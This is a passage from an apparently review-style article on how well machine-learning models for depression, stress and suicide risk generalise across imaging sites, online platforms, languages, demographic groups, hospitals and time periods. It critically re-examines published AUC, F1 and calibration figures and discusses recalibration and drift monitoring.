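Members of the same group have also studied autism. In *Generalizable neuromarker for autism spectrum disorder across imaging sites and developmental stages*, Itahashi, Yamashita and colleagues (2023) describe a brain marker that they consider generalisable across scanners and age groups. Generalising across age groups is hard because the brain changes so much during childhood and adolescence that a model could easily misclassify a difference in development as a difference in diagnosis.

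### EEG at other sites

EEG also has site effects. Laboratories use different amplifiers and numbers of electrodes, and they clean the recordings differently. Eye movements and muscle activity produce electrical signals that can swamp those from the brain, and the choice of filter affects how much of this interference remains.

Metin and colleagues used a neural network called GoogleNet on EEG data to tell 77 patients with treatment-resistant depression from 43 whose depression was not resistant. Its accuracy was 90.05%, and 73.33% in external validation. This study is probably the source of a figure given by Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues, who report that the AUC of an EEG neural network fell from 0.99 to 0.73 on new data. They cite a review by Baydili, Tasci and Tasci (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Psychiatry*, in which the Metin study is the closest match. However, the 0.73 in that study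 is an accuracy, not an AUC, and the 0.99 does not match its results.

The corrected figures still show a large drop, and the model may do no better on external patients than labelling everyone as treatment-resistant, which would have been right for 64% of the original patients. Its external accuracy of 73.33% corresponds to 11 correct answers out of 15 or 22 out of 30, which suggests a small group. If the group had 30 patients, the standard error would be about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between 73.33% and 64%.

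Other EEG results in the review show that performance can drop this much even without a new site. In a study of 24 people with depression and 25 healthy people, Earl and colleagues' three models had accuracies of 90% to 95%, but only 60%, 70% and 80% in testing. The test results are consistent with training on 39 people and testing on 10, which would mean the models classified six, seven and eight people correctly. A model of stress in 310 people fell from 93% to 74% in what appears to be a test that left out one person at a time.

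One depression study described earlier pooled EEG datasets. If the share of patients differs between pooled datasets, a model can use differences in equipment to predict who is a patient, as the ENIGMA models probably did with scanners. Testing the model on a whole dataset left out of training would show whether it relies on these differences.

Foundation models might help, because a network trained on recordings from many laboratories could learn features that don't depend on the equipment. But one such model that Racz and Csukly tested did far worse in Budapest than in Moscow, even with a separate final classifier for each group. A hospital using the model this way would first need its own diagnosed patients to train that classifier, and more patients to test it.

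## Do models of posts, speech and phone data work on other people and platforms?

Posts, speech and phone records are much cheaper to collect than brain scans, but they vary for many reasons besides illness. Posts vary with the website and the year, speech with the language and how it was recorded, and phone use with age, job and income.

### Posts from another platform

Abdrazakh, Ismailova and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures for Classifying Depressive Content*, trained models to pick out posts that suggest depression. They used 19,800 English texts from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook. Three of the models were a CNN, a simple network that looks for short phrases; BERT, a language model trained on general text; and MentalBERT, a version of BERT trained further on writing about mental health. Their F1 scores, in percent, were:

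| Test | CNN | BERT | MentalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, all three platforms | 79.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Cross-validation, Reddit and Twitter | 82.8 | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Trained on Reddit, tested on Twitter | 79.3 | 86.8 | 89.3 |
| Trained on Twitter, tested on Reddit | 80.1 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| Trained on both, tested on Facebook | 78.6 | 85.9 | 88.8 |

The team compared the last three rows with the cross-validation results and concluded that BERT lost 5 to 6.5 points on a new platform. But the paper does not say whether cross-validation kept each user's posts together, as the fixed split did for Reddit and Twitter. Compared with the fixed split, BERT lost only 1 to 3 points and the CNN almost nothing. The paper also describes the CNN as less robust to a change of platform, but its score fell less than BERT's in both comparisons.

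Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, found a far larger loss. They trained four models on 35,556 posts from the data-sharing site Kaggle, each labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. One model had already been exposed to the Reddit data used for testing. The other three had an AUC, averaged over the four labels, of 0.98 to 0.99 on held-out Kaggle posts, 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit comments and 0.60 to 0.61 on tweets. These three models labelled 41% to 46% of tweets correctly, while labelling every tweet normal would have been correct for 44%. They were also overconfident on tweets, with an average gap of more than 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

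Much of this loss probably comes from the labels rather than the platforms. The Reddit and Twitter datasets are labelled by emotion, so the researchers had to convert those labels into mental health categories. On Reddit, for example, they counted sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment as depression, and anger and annoyance as stress. A comment expressing disappointment with a film would therefore count as depression, and even a perfect detector of depression would do badly on this test. The texts also differed in length, averaging 118 words on Kaggle, 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter. The Kaggle collection mixed posts from several platforms, so the test did not cleanly compare one platform with another.

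When Pall and Yadav trained the models a little further on labelled examples from the new platform (625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter), the AUC rose by 0.216 on average. This rise may mean that the models mainly had to learn what the new labels meant, though a few hundred examples could also have taught them the platform's style.

The definition of depression can change when a model is moved between datasets, even on the same platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes three Reddit datasets. Two label users as depressed if they say they have a diagnosis, but only one of those two excludes posts from mental health forums. The third labels users as depressed if they take part in a support forum.

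Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, reported substantial losses in performance when they moved depression models between platforms. They also found several confounding factors that could inflate performance estimates. Part of the measured loss on a new platform may therefore come from an inflated original estimate, which makes it hard to say how much is due to the platform.

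Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, combined 67 studies published between 2022 and 2025 and found that only five had trained a model on one platform and tested it on another. They report that in these tests the correlation between predictions and labels fell by an average of 0.425, while F1 fell by only 4.5%. The correlation figure deserves little trust because, of the three papers cited for it, one is about identifying cell types from gene activity and another dates from 2018, before the review's period.

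In the review, 76.5% of the labels came from human annotation, mostly of a text's mood, and only 7.4% came from clinicians or medical records. Models trained on questionnaires or clinical assessments performed significantly worse than models trained on annotators' tags. The correlation averaged 0.75 for classifying single posts as depressed or not, 0.53 for classifying users, and 0.25 for estimating the severity of a user's depression. High scores in this field therefore mostly reflect how well models recognise sad posts, which is easier than recognising depressed people and less useful to a clinic.

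### Posts from another year

People and their language both change over time. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) returned to a well-known 2015 Twitter dataset of 477 people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 872 controls. They collected newer tweets from 444 of the people with a disclosed diagnosis and 172 of the controls, then divided the tweets into three periods.

For each period, they took 250 random tweets per person and trained a logistic regression on how often each word or phrase occurred. They removed tweets that mentioned a diagnosis or used mental health keywords. They trained on 60% of the people and tested on the other 40%, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average AUCs were:

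| Trained on | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The old model did about as well on later tweets as the models trained on those tweets, so retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for an ageing model, did not help here. Newer tweets may be more like those the model will be used on, but more time has passed since the people who wrote them were labelled. Someone who disclosed a diagnosis in 2014 may have recovered by 2019, and the dataset still counts them as depressed.

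To see how many labels were out of date, one researcher read up to 30 tweets per person from each period, choosing those that most raised the model's estimate of depression. Among people who had disclosed a diagnosis, 164 of 215 (76%) showed some evidence of depression in the first period, 49 of 107 (46%) in the second and 31 of 79 (39%) in the third. Two other readers agreed with these judgements only moderately, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the decline is large.

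The AUC fell surprisingly little, from 0.71 when 76% of the depressed group showed signs of depression to 0.68 when 39% did. If the model could only pick out people who still showed signs, and everyone else in the depressed group looked just like the controls, the AUC would have fallen to about 0.61.

Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the model had partly learned to recognise the kind of person who announces a diagnosis on Twitter. These users often discussed sex, drugs and family conflict in public, and they often got into arguments. Many ran fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, while daily horoscopes were unusually common among the controls. Such habits can outlast an episode of depression, so a model that relies on them would keep its accuracy on this dataset for years but miss depressed people who keep quiet about their illness. Alternatively, the readers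 may have overlooked real signs of depression, since they saw only a few tweets per person and some signs, such as frequent use of "I", are easy for a human to miss.

Language can also change over time. The word "isolation" was probably a better sign of depression in 2019 than in April 2020, when governments were telling everyone to isolate. *The Problem of Semantic Shift* (2022) describes a classifier that, when run on posts from the general Reddit population, estimated that depression had risen by more than 50% after the pandemic began. Other analyses of online text gave different results, and public health officials could not rely on any of them. Without up-to-date clinical labels, nobody could tell how much of the estimated rise was illness and how much was a change in what people were writing about.

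Tang and colleagues propose that, besides reporting accuracy, developers measure a model's error against the PHQ-9, follow its scores over weeks, and ask clinicians whether its explanations are plausible. These tests need to be used together because a model that has learned a lasting personality trait would pass a simple test of stability but keep classifying people as depressed after they had recovered. Comparing its scores with repeated questionnaires from the same people would reveal this error. Only four of the 67 studies attempted to predict how symptoms would develop.

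### Speech in another language

A new speech dataset often differs from the old one in language, task and microphones all at once. *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used E-DAIC's English interviews and MODMA, a set of Mandarin recordings from 52 people. The researchers cut the speech into three-second segments and converted each into a list of numbers with WavLM, a network trained on 94,000 hours of English. They then trained classifiers on these numbers and gave each person the label that most of their segments received.

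Two simple classifiers trained on English labelled all ten Mandarin test speakers as healthy, including the five who were depressed. A more complex classifier, using a larger version of WavLM, identified all five depressed speakers but also labelled four of the five healthy ones as depressed.

Such opposite failures can happen when a new dataset shifts all of a model's outputs to one side of the cut-off. The model may still rank the speakers usefully. In a related experiment, a classifier trained on both languages had an AUC of about 0.8 on segments from the Mandarin test speakers, yet it identified only one or two of the five depressed people. It might have identified more with a cut-off chosen on a separate group of Mandarin speakers.

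The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of language than it seems. Only five of the speakers were depressed, so a measured sensitivity of zero is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to about 50%. The same simple classifiers had an AUC of only 0.54 on these ten people even when trained on other Mandarin speakers, which left little room for a change of language to reduce accuracy. In a larger test on all 52 speakers, the team's own method for aligning the two languages reached an F1 of 0.640, but calling everyone depressed would have scored 0.613. The recordings also differ in format, since people talked freely in the English interviews and followed a more structured procedure in the Mandarin ones.

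Some earlier results for this pair of languages look much better because segments from the same speaker appeared in both the training and test data. When Pattanayak and colleagues deliberately repeated this mistake with their own Mandarin data, F1 rose from 0.628 to 0.856. They point to a study that split its data this way and reported 81.1% accuracy on Chinese speech.

Speech models of depression may not transfer well between English and Mandarin. Depressed people often speak with less variation in pitch, but *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior* (2026) argues that mood has less room to affect pitch in Mandarin, which uses it to tell words apart. The paper also describes slower speech as a sign that may transfer better. In remote recordings of English, Spanish and Dutch speakers, slower speech went with more severe depression in all three languages. That is encouraging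 for European languages but doesn't show whether the link holds in tonal ones.

Other tests of transfer are mixed:

- *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) found that models trained on MODMA did poorly on every other dataset. It blames the dataset's small size and unusual speaking tasks, which again makes language only one of several suspects.
- *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) moved models to people who spoke another language and also had multiple sclerosis, and reports only a modest loss with acoustic features. When its best model for the new group called someone not depressed, it was right 88% of the time. It was less reliable when it called someone depressed. Both figures depend on how common depression was in the sample.

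Transcripts avoid the problems of pitch and microphones, and software can translate them. *MLlm-DR* (2025) trained a model on Chinese interviews and tested it on E-DAIC, translating the text to bridge the two languages. Its F1 was 0.68, the same as that of a general language model with no training on depression interviews. The trained model raised fewer false alarms but missed more depressed people, and its average error on the questionnaire score was slightly smaller, at 4.04 points instead of 4.23. The Chinese training therefore helped a little with severity but not with F1, so the paper's description of this performance as robust seems too strong.

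### Phone data from larger groups

A phone can record where its owner goes and when they unlock the screen, and software can estimate sleep from the gaps between unlocks. In small studies, models using such data detected depression about as accurately as general practitioners. Models did worse in larger and more varied studies. *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) cites several in which accuracy was only slightly better than chance. One was GLOBEM, which tested models of behaviour across different datasets, and another covered college students in eight countries.

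To find out why, Adler and colleagues followed 650 Android users across the United States for 16 weeks between 2019 and 2021. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 every three weeks, and the team used two weeks of phone data to predict whether the score would be 10 or more. The team deliberately over-represented people with depressive symptoms, so 46% of the scores were 10 or more. They trained each model on 520 people and tested it on the other 130, rotating the groups until everyone had been tested.

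The best model, a random forest, had an AUC of 0.55. Within some groups it did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.46 among people with family incomes below $20,000 and 0.45 among the uninsured.

The model also ranked people badly across groups. A depressed person with a job received a higher risk score than a healthy person from another employment group, such as the unemployed, only 43% of the time. Healthy unemployed people scored lower than depressed people from other groups only 38% of the time. The model had partly learned who was out of work, so a service that used it to offer help would tend to contact healthy unemployed people and overlook depressed employed people. The model also underestimated depression in men, who are already less likely to seek treatment.

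### The same behaviour, opposite meanings

The team then looked at how each behaviour related to depression within different groups. Several relationships changed direction. The numbers below show how the log odds of depression changed when a behaviour increased by one standard deviation:

| Behaviour | Went with less depression | Went with more depression |
|---|---|---|
| More phone use in the morning | Ages 18–25 (−0.77) | Ages 65–74 (+0.60) |
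| More regular daily movement | Employed (−0.16) | On disability (+0.44) |
| More regular daily movement | Income $60,000–$99,999 (−0.21) | Income under $20,000 (+0.30) |
| More time in transit | Insured (−0.15) | Uninsured (+0.32) |

Young adults who used their phones one standard deviation more in the morning had about half the odds of depression, while people aged 65 to 74 with the same increase had about 80% higher odds. Adler and colleagues suggest that young people use phones for entertainment and company, while older people use them more for necessary communication. Poorer people's movement may include travel to deal with a benefits office, or to reach a job that exposed them to infection during the pandemic.

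This is concept shift between groups, so collecting more data from one group can't fix it and can make the model worse for the other. The study had 60 people aged 18 to 25 and 22 aged 65 to 74. Suppose a model's only input is morning phone use, and it averages the two groups' effects, weighted by group size. The average is −0.40, which is already in the wrong direction for the older group. If the researchers recruit 600 young adults and no more older people, it becomes −0.72, even further from the older group's correct effect of +0.60.

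The model needs data from both groups and a way to treat them differently. A logistic regression needs a term that combines age with phone use, because adding age alone raises or lowers the risk for everyone of a given age but leaves the effect of morning phone use the same for all. A random forest can learn such combinations by itself, given enough examples. However, Adler and colleagues cite earlier work in which demographic information did not improve predictions, perhaps because people of the same age or income still differ too much.

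The evidence for any single reversal is fairly weak. The older group had only 22 people, and the 95% interval for their effect runs from 0.07 to 1.12. The team compared many behaviours across many groups, so some reversals would appear by chance. The three reversals for movement support each other to some extent, but the poor, disabled and uninsured groups overlap. The study also took place around the pandemic, when the reasons for leaving home were unusual.

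It is also unclear how much of the poor accuracy these reversals explain, because phone data may contain little information about depression in anyone. Training a separate model for each group would help settle this. If the reversals are the main problem, those models should score clearly above 0.55 on new people from their own group.

### A model for each person?

The researchers favour models for specific populations over a single model for everyone. *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, a summary by the study's funder, the National Institute of Mental Health, repeats this advice. But each model would be trained on fewer people. Only 43 of the 650 participants were uninsured, for example. Someone also has to decide which groups matter, and dividing people by age, income and insurance together would produce very small groups even in a large study.

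A personalised model learns from one person's history, so morning phone use doesn't have to mean the same thing in other people. If a 70-year-old woman who usually picks up her phone at nine starts picking it up at five, the model can compare this with her past mornings and how she felt on them.

Adler and colleagues raised the AUC from 0.55 to 0.68 through personalisation. But they got an AUC above 0.80 without any phone data, by assuming that each person's first PHQ-8 score would never change. Since personalisation usually needs at least one questionnaire from the user anyway, a model adds nothing unless it predicts better than this baseline.

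The comparison also shows why the AUC is a poor measure of a personalised model. If half the people in a study were depressed throughout and the other half were well throughout, repeating each person's first answer would give a perfect AUC of 1.00. Yet this method could never warn that somebody was getting worse, which is the main reason to monitor a person by phone. A better test would include only people whose symptoms changed and check whether the model detected the change.

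Personalised models also need a lot of data from each user. This study had six outcomes per person over 16 weeks, far too few to learn one person's pattern from scratch. A new user has no history, and someone who has never been depressed while using the app has given the model no example of their depression. Adler and colleagues did not test whether changes in a person's behaviour predict changes in their mood, but they cite recent work in which phone data predicted such changes poorly too.

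## Do suicide-risk models hold up across hospitals and over time?

Health services already hold records on most people who will attempt suicide, so a model can score every patient's risk without anyone having to share phone data or fill in a form. Josselyn, Sawant and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* that 83% of Americans who die by suicide received health care in the year before, and that about half had no mental health diagnosis. A model might therefore identify some at-risk people whom a psychiatrist never sees.

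### From a health record to a risk score

Most of these models use the coded parts of a patient's record, such as diagnoses, prescriptions, past admissions, age and sex. *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach* (Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues, 2020) uses the simplest model to follow, a naive Bayes classifier. It compares how common each possible entry in a record is among people who later attempted suicide and among everyone else.

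Suppose that 4% of patients who later attempted suicide had a certain diagnosis, against 0.5% of other patients, a ratio of 8, and that 30% of the first group had a certain prescription, against 15% of the second, a ratio of 2. For a patient with both, the model multiplies the odds of an attempt by 16. If 1% of all patients make an attempt, the odds rise from 1:99 to 16:99, a probability of about 14%. The method treats the entries as independent, so it double-counts codes for much the same problem, and its probabilities tend to be too extreme. Other teams use random forests, or logistic regression with a penalty that drops weak predictors.

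A suicide-risk model depends on what staff write down as well as on the patient's health, and recording habits change. When American hospitals moved to a new edition of the diagnostic codes in 2015, the codes used to identify suicide attempts changed. Barak-Corren and colleagues left a sixth health system out of their study partly for this reason. A clinic may start giving every patient a depression questionnaire that it used to give only to those who seemed unwell, which changes what a missing score means. If software files video appointments under a new code, a move to telehealth can look like a drop in care. And when patients lose their insurance or their local clinic closes, they have few new records, so a model can score them as if they were healthy.

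These problems affect all models built on health records. *BEDS-Bench* (Avati, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2021) trained models on some groups of intensive-care patients and tested them on others. Every learning method tested generalised poorly, although some of the groups were extremely different, such as adults and newborns.

### A high AUC with mostly false alarms

The AUC does not reflect how rare cases are, so a model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. A sensitivity of 46% and a specificity of 95% are typical of models with an AUC of about 0.80. If 500 of 100,000 patients will attempt suicide, such a model flags 230 of them and 4,975 of the other 99,500. Only 4.4% of the flagged patients attempt suicide, and the model misses 270 patients who do.

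The same model's alarms are more often correct where the outcome it predicts is more common. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) calculated the share of correct alarms in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, for a model that flags future cases ten times as often as other people. The share was 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment.

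### Five tests of increasing difficulty

Barak-Corren and colleagues sent their code to five American health systems. Each system trained the model afresh on half its patients and tested it on the other half, so the study tested a method rather than a finished model. In *Stability of Suicide Risk Prediction Models During Changes in Health Care Delivery*, Simon, Cruz and colleagues (2023) took a model built on visits from 2009 to mid-2015 and applied it to visits from late 2015 to 2019 in four health systems. Josselyn and colleagues tested models at a new institution by applying the published weights of models from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems, to patients of UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts.

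In *External validation, recalibration and updating of the OxSATS risk model for suicide*, Lagerberg, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2026) tested OxSATS, a model developed from Swedish registers, on people who came to a hospital in Oxford. OxSATS uses 11 predictors to estimate the risk of suicide after self-harm. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran a model inside the live record system of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Whenever an adult registered for a hospital stay, an emergency visit or day surgery, software used five years of the patient's history to calculate the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days, but clinicians did not see the result.

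| Test | Data | Outcome | AUC | Sensitivity | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barak-Corren and colleagues: retrained in five systems | 3.7 million patients | First recorded attempt, no fixed window | 0.71–0.76 | 33–39% at 90% specificity | Not reported |
| Simon and colleagues: later years | 13.1 million visits | Self-harm or suicide within 90 days | 0.84–0.85 | Similar to newly fitted models | Similar to original |
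| Josselyn and colleagues: new institution | 755,322 visits | Attempt within 90 days | 0.67 primary care, 0.65 mental health care | 25% and 3% at 99% specificity | Not reported |
| Lagerberg and colleagues: new country | 16,130 patients | Suicide within 12 months | 0.73 | No cut-off used | Predicted 75% too many deaths |
| Walsh and colleagues: live system | 115,905 predictions | Attempt within 30 days | 0.80 | 50% or 16% at 90% specificity, depending on setting | Very poor before correction |

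Barak-Corren and colleagues' models had similar AUCs across the five systems but differed greatly from one another. One code for bipolar depression was associated with 7.5 times the odds of a suicide attempt in the original Boston system, but 0.9 times the odds in Houston. Using the Boston weights in Houston would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat, which the team gives as a reason for retraining.

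A more serious weakness of the study is that the model used data up to the attempt for people who attempted suicide, but the whole record for everyone else. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, object that no clinic could use a model this way, because nobody knows in advance when an attempt will happen. The AUCs therefore don't show how well the model would predict later attempts if it were used at an ordinary appointment.

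Simon and colleagues' results are the best evidence that a suicide-risk model can keep performing well over time. The AUC was 0.851 in the original data and stayed between 0.840 and 0.849 in later data, even though the health systems were introducing suicide prevention programmes at the time. New models fitted for each year were no better, with AUCs from 0.790 to 0.853. The main change was that later models used depression questionnaires more often, because clinics recorded them more often. But the study covered only specialist mental health care in a few health systems, and it ended before the pandemic moved much of that care online.

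### Why did the model do worse in Massachusetts?

The models that Josselyn and colleagues tested came from the same research network and had AUCs of about 0.85 in the original data. The drop to 0.67 and 0.65 may be partly because the network's health systems both insure and treat their patients, so their records also cover much of the care patients receive elsewhere. UMass records probably miss more of this outside care and more earlier suicide attempts, which are among the strongest predictors. The UMass data also run from 2017 to January 2025, so they include the pandemic.

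Josselyn and colleagues conclude that models need training on local data. When they retrained a logistic regression on UMass visits, its AUC rose to 0.76 in primary care and up to 0.92 in mental health care. Another model reached 0.98 in mental health care, with 99% of its alarms correct. That is far better than any other result in this field and very likely due to data leakage. The team appears to have split the data by visit rather than by patient, so visits before the same attempt could be in both the training and test sets. This problem doesn't affect the low scores of the original weights, so the poor transfer is real, but the benefit of retraining is uncertain.

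A suicide-risk model can transfer well to a new population. Haroz, Rebman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, tested two published models on 16,835 adults. For attempts within 90 days, one model had an AUC of 0.81 and the other 0.68, compared with 0.66 for the existing screening indicator.

In Oxford, OxSATS ranked patients nearly as well as in Sweden, where its c-index (the equivalent of AUC for outcomes that occur over time) was 0.77. But its predicted risks were too high, with about 186 suicides predicted and 106 observed. Suicide was less common than among the Swedish patients, and some predictors were defined differently. In Sweden, 44% of patients had a recent psychiatric diagnosis. The closest item in the Oxford data was a clinician's judgment that mental health problems had contributed to the self-harm,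 which applied to 15%. The Oxford data also didn't include current psychiatric medication, so the team used the Swedish average for every patient.

Lagerberg and colleagues then recalibrated the model, and the expected number of deaths matched the actual number. This was almost bound to happen, because they recalibrated and checked the model on the same patients. Testing it on a later group of Oxford patients would be fairer.

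### What happened in a live system

The Vanderbilt model had an AUC of 0.90 in the research data and 0.80 in live use. Spittal and colleagues found a similar gap for models of self-harm, which had a pooled AUC of 0.93 in studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, but 0.80 in studies that followed a whole group of patients. Selected controls are often easier to tell from cases than ordinary patients are.

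The AUC of 0.80 is an average over very different settings. It was 0.84 in the general adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54, barely above chance, in the psychiatric hospital. Nearly all psychiatric patients have the diagnoses and prescriptions that mark someone as high-risk in a general hospital, so these entries do little to distinguish higher-risk patients from the rest. Psychiatric staff also try to prevent attempts by the patients they think most at risk, which makes attempts harder to predict.

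In Walsh and colleagues' study, the model seems to have performed much worse where staff also screened every patient in person. The top-scoring tenth of visits preceded only 7 of 45 attempts in those settings, compared with 29 of 58 where staff did not screen everyone. Walsh and colleagues nonetheless describe the model as accurate in non-psychiatric settings with or without universal screening. The numbers are small, and the screened settings probably included the psychiatric hospital, but a hospital that already screens everyone might gain little from this model. Even where staff did not screen everyone, only one in 225 of the top-scoring visits preceded an attempt.

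The predicted probabilities were also far too high. About 20% of people in the training data had attempted suicide, but only about 0.1% of the live visits preceded an attempt. The calibration slope and intercept that Walsh and colleagues report imply that a predicted risk of 50% meant an actual risk of about 0.4%. They corrected the predictions with a simple logistic regression fitted to the first five months. In the next five months, the corrected predictions passed a calibration test that the original ones had failed, though with so few attempts the test could easily have missed moderate errors.

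### Should the models decide who gets help?

Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies covering 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the models had a sensitivity of 45% to 46% and a specificity of 93% to 95%. At the rates of suicide and self-harm in those studies, 6% to 17% of alarms were correct. The reviewers conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment, since more than half of the people who later harm themselves would be classed as low-risk. They also found the models no more accurate than older risk questionnaires, which guidelines in several countries advise against using to allocate care. They recommend instead that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm get an assessment of their needs, treatment for risk factors that can change, and proven forms of aftercare.

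Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 167 models and call blanket criticism of this kind "not evidence-based". Only 14 of the models had any external validation. In external tests, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to models in other branches of medicine. The review names five models with good discrimination and calibration in external tests. However, four of them come from the network whose models did poorly in Massachusetts, and the two that predict suicide deaths overestimated the risk of the highest-scoring patients by a factor of two to four.

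Both reviews have co-authors with a stake in the conclusions. Two of Seyedsalehi's co-authors helped build OxMIS, the fifth of the recommended models, and one of Spittal's co-authors led the Australian and New Zealand guideline on self-harm.

In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue that critics rely too much on the share of alarms that are correct. A model can give a probability instead of labelling a patient "high risk" or "low risk", and the probability at which a clinician should act depends on the action. A false alarm matters much less if it leads to a phone call than to a hospital admission.

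Defenders also compare the models with current practice, in which clinicians use their judgement to decide who gets a follow-up appointment. Tran, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Risk stratification using data from electronic medical records better predicts suicide risks*, found that a model did better than clinicians' ratings on an 18-point checklist. Haroz and colleagues compared two models with screening and found that both did better, though only one clearly did. Direct comparisons like these, on the same patients, are more informative than comparing averages from separate reviews, but there are few of them.

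The two sides are partly answering different questions. If a hospital can offer good aftercare to everyone who comes in after self-harm, it has no need to rank them, and a low score could wrongly reassure staff. But a health system with 100,000 patients and staff for only 5,000 calls has to choose whom to phone. Choosing at random would reach about 5% of those who will attempt suicide, while a model with the pooled accuracy would reach about 46%. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which, at 95% specificity, follow-up contact was cost-effective if the model's sensitivity was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy if it was at least 36%. The pooled sensitivity is above both thresholds, but the models in Massachusetts and in Vanderbilt's screened settings might not be, so a health system would need to check its own model's sensitivity first.

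Identifying high-risk patients helps only if the follow-up works. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a model to identify the 0.1% of patients at highest risk. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (2022) summarises a study that linked this programme to more safety plans, fewer psychiatric admissions and fewer recorded suicide attempts. It also notes that there was not yet any evidence that such models give any benefit beyond routine screening. Overall, the evidence reasonably supports using a well-tested model to offer extra contact, but it does not support using a low score to refuse care.

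### When an alert changes the outcome

Recalibrating a model can do harm once clinicians act on its alerts, because an alert that prevents an attempt looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 5% risk, so that 50 would attempt suicide without extra help. Staff phone all of them and prevent 20 attempts. The hospital then records 30 attempts, or 3%, and the model appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these records, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 3%. If staff phone only patients with a predicted risk above 4%, they will stop calling this group, and attempts will return to 50 per 1,000.

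Refitting the model causes the same problem less visibly. If patients with a previous attempt always get extra help, a previous attempt will look less dangerous in the new data, and the model will give it less weight. Alerts can also look more accurate than they are, because staff ask flagged patients about suicide more often and record more of what they hear.

Running a model silently, as Vanderbilt did, prevents its alerts from affecting patients' outcomes. Walsh and colleagues suggest including the available treatments in the model once the alerts are switched on, so that it could estimate each patient's risk without extra help. This requires good records of who received which treatment. A hospital can also compare patients just above the cut-off with patients just below it. Their risks are nearly the same, but only the first group gets the calls, so any difference in outcomes is mostly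 due to the calls. When the outcome is rare, this comparison needs very many patients.

### Watching for drift and choosing a repair

A hospital can monitor a model every week, without waiting for outcomes, by tracking how many patients have a questionnaire score, how often each important code appears, and what share of patients the model flags. A sudden jump usually means a change in software or coding, so the hospital may need to fix the data feed rather than the model.

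Checking the predictions takes longer because the hospital has to wait 30 or 90 days for the outcomes and then needs enough of them. The Vanderbilt study recorded 129 attempts in 296 days, or about 13 a month. A monthly count with that average would usually vary between 6 and 20 by chance alone, and in practice the spread would be wider because some people made several attempts. A single month can therefore reveal only a very large error. Pooling six months or a year of data is more reliable, but a faulty model could stay in use for longer.

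The remedy depends on which measure has worsened. Seyedsalehi and colleagues advise simple recalibration if only the predicted probabilities are inaccurate, as in Oxford, and more extensive updating if the model ranks patients poorly by risk, as in Massachusetts. They recommend building a new model only if no existing one suits the patients or if the hospital doesn't record the predictors that a good model needs.

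There is little reason to refit a model on a fixed schedule while it still works, since Simon and colleagues gained nothing from fitting a new model each year. In a smaller health system, refitting can do harm. The UMass primary care training set had 320 predictors but only 182 visits that preceded a suicide attempt, so a model refitted on it could easily fit chance patterns. A more complex model may not help either. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) found that complex methods and more detail on the timing of events brought no improvement.

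Hospitals often can't repair a published model, because only 28 of the 167 models in Seyedsalehi and colleagues' review came in a form others could use. If a hospital does get one, it should run the repaired version alongside the old one with alerts off before switching them back on.

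## Which training methods reduce losses on new data?

Recalibration and updating repair a model after it has done badly on local patients. Researchers can also try to train a model so that it loses less in the first place. Their options depend on what the new clinic can supply:

| Method | Data needed from the new clinic |
|---|---|
| Pooling data from many places | None |
| Learning features meant to hold everywhere | None, but the training data must come from several places |
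| Aligning features with local data | Recordings, scans or texts without diagnoses |
| Fine-tuning | Recordings, scans or texts with diagnoses |

Features here are the numbers a network calculates from a recording, scan or text on the way to its prediction.

### Pooling and fine-tuning

Pooling data from several hospitals makes a model rely less on cues that hold at only one of them. If a certain background hum goes with depression at one hospital but not at four others, a model trained on all five will give the hum little weight. But pooling can make results on new data worse when the proportion of patients to healthy people differs between hospitals, because recognising the hospital then helps the model predict who is a patient, as happened with the ENIGMA brain scans. Taking equal numbers of patients and healthy people from each hospital prevents this but leaves some data unused.

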